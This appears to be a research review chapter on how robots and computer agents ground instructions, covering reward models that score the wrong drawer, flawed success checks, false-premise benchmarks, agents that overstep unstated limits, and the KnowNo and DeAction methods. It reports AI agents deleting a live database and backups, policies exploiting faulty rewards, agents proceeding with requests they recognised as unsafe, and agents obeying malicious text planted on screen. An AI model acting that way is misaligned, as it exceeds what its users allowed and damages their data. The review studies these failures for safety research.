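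Resetting the unnamed objects also hides damage. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the mug, the new pictures show the glass upright, and the reward doesn't fall. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer at all still rose by 4.7 points with the repaired reward, about as much as with the reward for true completion. Neither reward penalises the robot for opening an extra drawer, even if the owner might not want it opened. The method also can't directly repair training in a real kitchen, because it needs a simulator in which software can put things back.

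### Scores that come too early or check the wrong thing

Reward models can also misjudge whether a task is finished. Gumbsch and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to judge whether a robot had picked up a can and placed it correctly, based on clips that ended at different moments of successful demonstrations. The model accepted every clip of a finished task, but it also accepted 26.1% of the clips that ended before the task was finished, often when the robot had only just picked up the can. When they trained a policy on such judgments in a nut-assembly task, the reward model's score rose steadily, but the policy never succeeded at the task.

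Demo2Reward rewords the reward model's instruction. A second VLM uses a few demonstrations and the reward model's errors to propose a more precise description. The method keeps a new wording if it does better on the demonstration clips, where avoiding false successes counts far more than recognising true ones. For the can, the best wording accepted no unfinished attempts but recognised only 68.8% of the finished ones. This trade-off is usually worthwhile, because a missed success slows learning while a false one gives the policy a wrong goal. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the optimised wording led to about as much success as a hand-written reward.

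Some of the best-performing wordings were false. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because that matched how the VLM interpreted the image. It worked as a reward for this VLM and this camera, but a person following it would look for the wrong stick.

Demo2Reward may do little to prevent wrong-object failures. Its clips all come from successful demonstrations, so the negative examples show the right object at an unfinished stage. A wording that rejects all of them could still count opening the wrong drawer as success.

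*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable these judges are in general by asking 13 models whether each of 2,197 robot attempts, drawn from 14 sources, had succeeded. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four. RoboReward-8B reached 0.62, less than the general-purpose model it was built from. All five specialised failure detectors did worse than their base models, some only slightly, so training on one collection of robot failures doesn't seem to carry over to others. *FailBench* did not test the newest general models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

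Navasardyan and colleagues also inspected some of the errors by hand and had the impression that models mostly catch wrong-object failures. The models' wrong verdicts more often concerned physical details, such as a gripper that had closed on nothing. The researchers didn't count these cases, and they mostly inspected errors by Gemma-4-31B-it, a much larger model than Robometer or RoboReward. An object of the wrong colour may also be easier to notice than the wrong one of several identical drawers. One source in FailBench allows a rough check, because half of its failures involve the wrong object. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 on that source and RoboReward scored 0.52. Larger general models may therefore avoid much of the problem that Luo and colleagues found, but anyone planning to rely on such a model should first run Luo's check on it.

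Training on the right failures can make models much better at judging physical details. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures of an attempt and asked which was closer to success. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. A small VLM they trained on one policy's own successes and failures was right 93.6% of the time. To address wrong-object errors, Luo and colleagues similarly recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene.

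Even a script that checks success using exact positions can encode the wrong goal. Chu and colleagues read 413 failed attempts by Claude Opus 5. The success check required something the instruction didn't mention in 79 of them and contradicted the instruction in 19, together about a quarter of the failures. For example, when the agent had to open a drawer, it pulled the drawer out by 62 to 136 mm in 14 attempts, but the check required more than 140 mm. When the task was to put the left moka pot on the stove, the agent placed the correct pot 1.2 mm from the centre of the burner, but the script checked the other pot.

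Li and colleagues cite this result and FailBench to argue that getting trustworthy evidence of what a robot has done is becoming a bottleneck. The classification is based on one model's attempts and the researchers' reading of them, so the exact share may not hold elsewhere. But the moka pot shows how a bad check becomes a bad goal. The check unfairly lowers a good robot's score when used as a test, and if it were used as a reward, it would teach the robot that "left" means the pot on the right.

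LIBERO's instruction to open a drawer doesn't say that the drawer must be more than 140 mm open to pass the check. In the demonstrations, the drawer ends up a median of 156 mm open, so a policy trained on them can pass without being told the threshold. An agent given only the instruction can't know the threshold. Part of the performance difference between trained policies and general-purpose agents on such tasks may therefore have nothing to do with understanding the instruction.

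### Pointing at the thing itself

These failures are small examples of a problem that John Wentworth described in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people's goals are usually about things in their own model of the world, such as drawers or a friend's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Someone who asks for an open drawer would not be satisfied with a camera image in which it merely looks open. To give a machine this goal, we would have to find the part of the machine's own model that corresponds to the drawer and make the goal depend on it. But the machine's model might divide the world up differently and contain no such part. In harder cases, people want things for entities that don't exist, so nothing in an accurate model could correspond to them.

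Robometer's reward depends on images, and it measured something only loosely connected to the middle drawer. Both rewards that worked used the simulator's record of where each object was, which was possible because the simulator has a separate variable for every drawer. Wentworth says we can't take this correspondence between variables and objects for granted.

Wentworth himself has suggested a reason for optimism, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different learning systems will form similar high-level concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. If so, a capable model will probably have something that corresponds to "drawer". The experiments on robots support this for ordinary objects, since probes can identify the requested object from the internal states of policies that fail to reach for it, and the best VLMs find most named things in a picture. These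 experiments give no evidence about concepts like a friend's happiness, which simulators don't represent.

### Knowing what was meant

Even if a machine has the right concept, it may not act on it. In *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care* (2013), Rob Bensinger argued that predicting what people mean and acting to bring it about are separate abilities. A machine's training or programming determines what it acts to bring about. Understanding its makers better improves its predictions, but doesn't guarantee that its goal will change. Bensinger was answering people who thought that a highly intelligent machine couldn't pursue a badly specified goal, because it would realise what its makers had meant. He argued that it could realise this and still pursue the goal it had been given.

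Richard Loosemore, one of the people Bensinger was answering, objected that such a machine would be incoherent. If it knew that its goal rested on a programming error and pursued it anyway, he doubted that it could reason well enough about anything else to be dangerous. Bensinger replied that the goal is an error by the makers' standards but not by the standard of the goal the machine actually has, so the machine has no reason to correct it.

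Matthew Barnett raised a more practical objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that language models can now judge many outcomes roughly as people would, so developers could use those judgements as the objective without needing a machine to care about people's intentions of its own accord. Defenders of the older argument, including Bensinger, replied that they had never expected machines to lack understanding, and that the hard part is still getting a machine to pursue what it understands.

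The robot experiments show that a real system can contain information about a request without that information controlling its action. For example, GR00T N1.7's activity identified the new object while the arm reached for the old one. This is a weak version of Bensinger's case, because carrying the word "milk" from layer to layer requires far less than understanding what the robot's owner wants. The mismatch isn't inevitable. When a robot-use agent writes down its target and the coordinates before each movement, the arm nearly always reaches for the object the agent named.

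*CriticHack* is more relevant to Barnett's proposal, because Robometer is a small, specialised learned judge used as an objective. Robometer failed because it couldn't identify which drawer the instruction meant, so its failure isn't evidence that a system can understand a goal without being motivated to pursue it. A more capable judge might fix the problem. But the judge has to be right about more than most attempts, because training reinforces the ones it wrongly scores highly until they become common.

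None of these experiments tests whether a machine that fully understood a request would pursue it. Researchers could get closer by repeating the drawer experiment with a policy that can also answer questions. They would train it on Robometer's scores, then ask it which drawer the instruction meant as its arm opened the upper one. If it answered "the middle drawer", that would be a modest real example of what Bensinger described.

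## What should an agent do when the instruction is incomplete, ambiguous or false?

A robot can ground and follow every word of an instruction and still disappoint its owner, because the owner may have left something out, got a fact wrong, or not known what was in the room.

An instruction can fall short in four ways. It may fit several things, as when somebody asks for the red mug and there are two on the table. It may refer to something that doesn't exist, as when somebody asks for the white bowl and the only bowl is black. It may omit a limit that the person cares about, as when somebody tells an agent to clear out a downloads folder and assumes that it will keep the only copy of a signed contract. Finally, it may conflict with what the person would want if they saw what the agent sees. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to share agenda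 notes with colleagues, but the document also contains private notes.

Grounding the words perfectly would not resolve any of these cases, because the missing information is about the person, and the words and the scene together may not contain it. As before, let *L*(*i*, *s*) be the set of executions that fit the instruction's literal words, and let *G*(*i*, *s*) be the set that the person would accept. With two red mugs, *L* includes moving either one, but *G* may include moving only one. With no white bowl, *L* is empty, but *G* may not be, since the person might accept the black one. For the downloads folder, *L* includes executions that delete the contract. For the agenda notes, *L* and *G* may not overlap.

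Grounding helps an agent notice some of these problems. If it searches the scene for "the red mug" and finds two, or none, it has evidence that something is wrong. With the folder and the notes, it finds exactly one match for every phrase, so grounding gives it no such evidence.

### Asking for something that isn't there

Robot policies seldom stop when an instruction doesn't fit the scene. *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called ICBench, which keeps the scenes from 30 LIBERO tasks but changes a word or two of each instruction so that it no longer fits. The changed instructions give the object a colour it doesn't have, do the same to the destination, do both, or replace the preposition, as in "put the wine bottle under the cabinet" when the bottle can only go on top. The researchers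 ran each version 50 times.

The table shows how often three policies completed the original task on LIBERO-Goal, with and without a remedy called IGAR.

| Policy | Valid instruction | Wrong object colour | Same, with IGAR | Wrong preposition | Same, with IGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 95.8% | 90.2% | 46.4% | 76.4% | 36.4% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 93.8% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 66.4% | 90.2% | 58.4% |

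A policy can't do well on LIBERO-Goal without the instruction, so these policies must have been using the words. They apparently matched the instruction to a familiar sentence, and they usually still acted when one word was wrong.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the change. If somebody asks for the "black plate" and the only plate is another colour, most people would use it and perhaps mention the colour, but nobody would accept a bottle on top of a cabinet as being under it. The policies completed the task nearly as often in both situations, which suggests they weren't distinguishing between them.

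IGAR (instruction-guided attention recalibration) changes attention weights while the policy runs. In many transformers, a few tokens called attention sinks get a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. IGAR finds them by their unusually large internal values. It then cuts attention to sinks in the text to 60% of its original level and divides the freed attention among the other text tokens, in proportion to what they already had. Suppose a sink gets 20% of the attention and the other text tokens get 10% between them, including 2% for "white". IGAR moves 8 percentage points from the sink to the other tokens, so their total rises to 18% and "white" gets 3.6%.

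This had almost no effect on π0.5. In the other two suites, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task at least 76% of the time with IGAR. π0 had the largest drops, but Zhang and colleagues used a different, contrastive version of the method for it, so those drops aren't evidence that redistributing attention works. With valid instructions, IGAR lowered average success by at most 1.5 points.

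The IGAR paper also tests π0 on a real arm with one task, putting a blue cube in a drawer. When the instruction didn't fit the scene, the arm with IGAR hovered or closed its gripper on nothing, which the paper calls a deserved failure. The owner might think the robot had broken. An arm that closes on nothing may also still have been trying to take the cube.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests eight vision-language-action models on 1,413 LIBERO tasks with a false premise, running each task from five starting states. Each instruction names an absent object, presupposes a spatial relation that doesn't hold, asks for something physically impossible, or contradicts itself. The benchmark compares each attempt with the same model's attempt at the valid version of the task from the same starting state.

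When the instruction contained a false premise, the policies still completed the original task in 22.5% (OpenVLA) to 77.2% (π0.5) of attempts. GR00T N1.7 completed it in 78.5% of attempts when the instruction named an absent object. Hou and colleagues also examined failed attempts at tasks that the policy had completed when given a valid instruction. On average, the gripper still moved 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as it had in the valid attempt, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. So a failed attempt often isn't a refusal, though the failures varied a great deal and some may have been real changes of course. The first 20 actions also closely resembled those of the valid attempt, but this is weaker evidence because an arm that starts in the same place can't get very far away in 20 steps.

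Telling the policies to check the premises first did not reliably help. With this prompt, π0-FAST's completion rate fell by 20.8 percentage points on tasks with false premises, but also by 38.8 points on valid tasks. OpenVLA's rates fell by 5.4 and 20.2 points, respectively. The prompt seems to have disrupted both policies in general, much as stray remarks disrupted π0.

Most VLAs output only movements, so they have no way to report that a bowl is missing. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained one that can also answer in words. Their method pairs true and false instructions for nine simulated tasks. Some false instructions are plausible, such as "open the middle block" in a scene with drawers, and others are absurd, such as "open the top elephant". The VLA carries out true instructions and responds to false ones by pointing out the problem or suggesting something the scene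 allows.

According to its project page, the *IVA* policy ("Instruct, Verify, Act") detected all of the plausible false requests and 97.78% of the absurd ones. It completed 42.67% of the valid tasks, compared with 38.67% for the baseline policy, a difference well within the margin of error. Training a robot to check premises, instead of just telling it to, therefore doesn't have to make it worse at ordinary work.

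The detection scores may overstate how well the method checks requests against the scene. If "elephant" appeared only in false requests during training, a model could learn to reject the word without looking at the scene. A harder test would use the same sentence in two scenes, one with the object and one without. Detecting a false premise also seems easier than handling it, since Hsieh and colleagues report a 58.89% gain over baselines in detection but only a 27.89% gain in successful responses.

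A robot searching for an object can't tell from a single look that the object is absent. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests navigation agents by asking them to find targets that don't exist, and warns that simply adding a "not found" action can make the agents give up too early.

General-purpose models often don't object to bad instructions by default, although they can always do so in words. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested VLMs as robot planners on 6,069 instructions that they should have declined, based on pictures from five robotics datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0%, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robot tasks, declined 16.5%. Better prompts and worked examples raised the Robotics model's rate to 93.6%, so it could evidently recognise most of the problems when prompted to look for them. But a planner that refused everything would score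 100%, so the gain is only useful if the same prompt doesn't also make the planner refuse reasonable requests.

### Limits that nobody mentioned

An agent can discover that a bowl is missing by looking for it, but it has no comparable way to discover that the person has left out a limit. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* that an instruction guaranteed to match the user's intent would have to list every relevant constraint, rule and expectation. Nobody could write such a list, and requiring one would defeat the purpose of using ordinary language.

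Acting on an incomplete instruction can do serious damage on computers that run a business. In a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS, an agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it deleted the live database and its backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. The person had meant the agent to work only in the staging environment, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for studying coding agents.

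One study tested agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a software project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The agents could act without asking for permission. Each task was worded in 32 ways, which differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how uniquely they identified the target, and how serious a mistake would be. The computer and the correct action stayed the same across all 32. A program compared the computer's state before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or gone further than necessary.

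The table gives shares of all runs. In the remaining runs, the agent mostly stopped without acting or asking.

| Agent software and model | Did only the right thing | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
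| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek-v4 nearly always acted, so it did the right thing most often and also overstepped most often. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only completed tasks. When the agents acted, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it identified the target uniquely, agents made the right change and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, this fell to 8.6%, and agents changed the wrong thing in 75.1%. In most of these failures, the description fit several possible targets. But even with a unique target, agents did more than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, which is closer to ignoring an unstated limit than to choosing the wrong target.

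Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). A careful person would slow down before changing a live system. The models in this study are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may well be more careful.

Shayegani and colleagues call the tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context "blind goal-directedness". Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks in three equal groups. In the first group, the request seems harmless until the agent sees the context, as with the private notes. In the second, something important is unclear. For example, one user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name and deleted all the files. In the third group, the goals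 are contradictory or impossible.

An automated judge found blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of runs across nine models, all but one of them from 2025. The agents fully carried out the unwanted action in 41.3% of runs. Claude Opus 4 showed blind goal-directedness least often, in 63.3% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. Instructing the agents to pause and reflect before each step lowered the rate of blind goal-directedness from 63.3% to 21.1% for Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1.

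Some of these runs resemble Bensinger's machine that understands what people meant and does something else. One user wanted to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which gives everyone full access. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this was insecure and that 700, which restricts access to the owner, would be safer, but it still set them to 777. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had requested it. In both cases the agent had the relevant knowledge but gave more weight to the literal request. This is less worrying than an agent pursuing a goal of its own, but it leaves the files just as exposed.

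Two studies from February 2026, which share several authors, looked at computer-use agents more broadly. Jones and colleagues searched for harmless, realistic requests that lead agents to do something harmful. They excluded simple slips, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save. In one example, an agent asked to set up a restricted account on a computer turned on password logins for every account. Vague requests to clean up also led agents to delete too much.

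The search started from ordinary OSWorld tasks in which Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's Operator had done no harm in five normal runs each. For Haiku, it succeeded from up to 72.5% of starting points in tasks with basic system software and up to 60.8% in tasks that involved several applications. Roughly one starting point in ten led to harm that the automated evaluator rated high or critical. Seven other agents then attempted 117 human-checked requests three times each. Between 35.0% and 53.8% of the requests led to harm at least once, depending on the agent. Like the BLIND-ACT rates, these come from deliberately looking for failures, so they show that such requests exist and that different agents share the weakness, but not how often a user would come across one.

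The other study, *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), tried to catch bad actions before they happen. It defines an action as aligned if it serves only the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and could reasonably contribute to the task, even if it is inefficient or fails. Annotators labelled 2,264 steps from 558 runs and found 1,000 misaligned ones. In 562 of these, the agent was obeying malicious text planted on the screen. Another 210 were harmful without any attack, and 228 were harmless but irrelevant. These proportions are a poor guide to normal use, because the researchers collected many runs from attack benchmarks and inserted deviations into others.

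The DeAction safeguard has a language model inspect each action before the agent carries it out. A quick check approves actions that clearly fit the user's request. For the rest, the model predicts the consequences and compares them with the request. If they don't match, it explains the problem to the agent so that it can try something else. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the inspector, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its warnings were correct. It detected actions that followed planted text more easily than the agent's own mistakes. With DeAction in use, the success rates of three agents on ordinary OSWorld tasks changed by −2.2 to +4.7 percentage points.

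However, DeAction has no more information about the user than the agent does. It can flag the deletion of a whole folder when the request was to tidy it, because most people would object to that. If the user cares about one particular file for a private reason, neither model is likely to account for that.

### Deciding when to ask

The obvious remedy for missing information is to ask for it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. In the paper's example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter.

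KnowNo first gives a language model the instruction and a text description of the scene, and the model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score, *f*. These probabilities can be very inaccurate, so KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

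This requires *N* practice scenes for which people have marked the correct option. For each scene *j*, the software calculates how far the model was from being certain of the correct answer:

κⱼ = 1 − *f*(correct option in scene *j*)

It sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as *q*, where ε is the share of new scenes in which the robot may be wrong and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scene, it keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

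Suppose there are nine practice scenes, with invented scores for the correct option of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20. The owner accepts an error rate of 20%, so ε = 0.2 and the position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest κ is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so the robot keeps options that score at least 0.35. In the kitchen, the scores might be:

| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
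| A: Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| B: Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.40 | Yes |
| C: Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.05 | No |
| D: Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.04 | No |
| E: An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and option A had scored 0.90, the robot would have acted without asking.

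The method works because, if the new scene is of the same kind as the practice scenes, its κ is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among the nine old values. The robot discards the correct option only if the new κ falls in one of the top two positions, which happens at most 20% of the time. If the owner allowed only 10%, the threshold would be 0.20, and the robot would ask a question when two options scored 0.70 and 0.22, which it would not have done before.

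Ren and colleagues used 400 practice scenes and adjusted ε slightly so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they used the lowest score the correct option received at any step. They report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

The guarantee holds only if new scenes resemble the practice scenes, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. It is also an average over all scenes, so a robot could meet an 80% target by being right about cups even if it is wrong about metal in microwaves.

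A newer agent can write a question whenever it likes, so the harder problem is deciding when one is worthwhile. Guessing where they should have asked was one of the main failures on *OSWorld 2.0*. A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *C* > *q*ₐ

where *p* is the chance of getting it wrong, *C* is the cost of the mistake and *q*ₐ is the cost of the question. If a robot has a 30% chance of moving the wrong mug and putting it right takes ten seconds, the expected loss is three seconds, and interrupting its owner is hardly worth it. If an agent has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong database and recovery takes 40 hours, the expected loss is 24 minutes, and it should ask.

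KnowNo uses one value of ε for every scene, so it doesn't account for *C*. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested don't seem to either. They asked more often as the target became less clear, but not consistently more often as the potential damage increased. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily turn an unclear target into a question by listing the candidates, whereas the danger of an action doesn't identify a particular missing fact to ask about. The software around the model also affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

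If an agent asks for permission too often, users may start approving requests out of habit. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them, because a careful user would approve the same share if 93% of the actions were fine. But Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for letting the agent do more without asking. Checks by another model don't take up the user's attention, but they take time. DeAction added an average of 7.2 seconds to each step, a quarter of the total time.

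Ji and colleagues therefore recommend asking for confirmation only before actions that are broad or hard to undo, and having the operating system enforce this for the riskiest ones. The database would then be safe even if the agent would not have asked on its own.

### Pictures, demonstrations, pointing and rules

People can also state a goal without words, or combine words with other signals such as pointing. Pointing is the simplest way to show which of two mugs somebody means, and it avoids requests for a bowl that isn't there. But it doesn't show what the robot should do with the mug, and sometimes the target is still unclear, as when someone points at a folder on a screen and could mean the folder or the files in it.

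A goal image shows the end state. A photograph of the mug beside the plate settles which side "left" means and how far away the mug should be, but it also shows the colour of the tablecloth and the position of every spoon, without indicating which of these details matter. It can't rule out the robot spilling coffee on the way and wiping it up, and it is little use for a goal such as "tell Maria that I'll be late".

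Demonstrations show how to do a task as well as the result, and a single demonstration helped GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo. They are the best choice for tasks that are hard to describe, such as folding a shirt. But they don't show why the demonstrator chose one object over another, so many of the policies could learn shortcuts.

Formal constraints are rules that software can check, such as "change no file outside this folder" or "keep the gripper ten centimetres from the glass". They are useful for limits that ordinary instructions leave out, and they hold even if the model misinterprets the request. But someone has to think of each rule, and a wrong rule can do the same damage as a wrong reward. The words in a rule also need grounding, which is harder for the glass, because the robot has to recognise it, than for the folder, which the file system can identify exactly.

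Combining words with pictures has produced good results on a real robot. *JEPA-WAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave a world-action model both the instruction and generated pictures of the finished task. An ordinary image generator made 1,024 pictures for each instruction, and training used one at random each time. The generator was not given an image of the robot's table, so the objects were often in the wrong places or looked different. A separate network therefore converted each picture into 64 tokens that kept the rough layout and discarded much of the detail. At run time, the system generates one picture per instruction.

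Researchers tested 11 tasks that share objects and movements, so that the robot can't work out the task from the scene alone. For example, it might have to put an egg on a plate or hand it over. Each policy made 110 attempts under each condition.

| Condition | π0 | FastWAM | JEPA-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes and instructions | 30.0% | 77.3% | 87.3% |
| Extra objects on the table | 7.3% | 47.3% | 74.5% |
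| Reworded instructions | 23.6% | 66.4% | 80.9% |

The comparison with FastWAM is the most informative because both models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same 1,370 demonstrations. The pictures helped most when there were extra objects. Generated pictures also worked better than real frames from the demonstrations in a test on eight of the tasks with 64 pictures per instruction. When there were extra objects, the success rate was 61.2% with generated pictures and 47.5% with real frames. Liu and colleagues think this is because the generated pictures vary more and show the important objects more prominently.

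These pictures contain no new information about what the person wants, because the generator works from the instruction alone. If there are two red mugs, it draws one. The pictures must help by making the meaning of the words easier for the policy to use, which improves grounding but leaves the instruction just as underspecified.

A robot could instead draw the real table with the mug in its new place and show the picture to the owner for approval before moving. If there were two red mugs, the picture would work as a clarifying question that the owner could answer in a second. But it would not show what the arm might knock over on the way.
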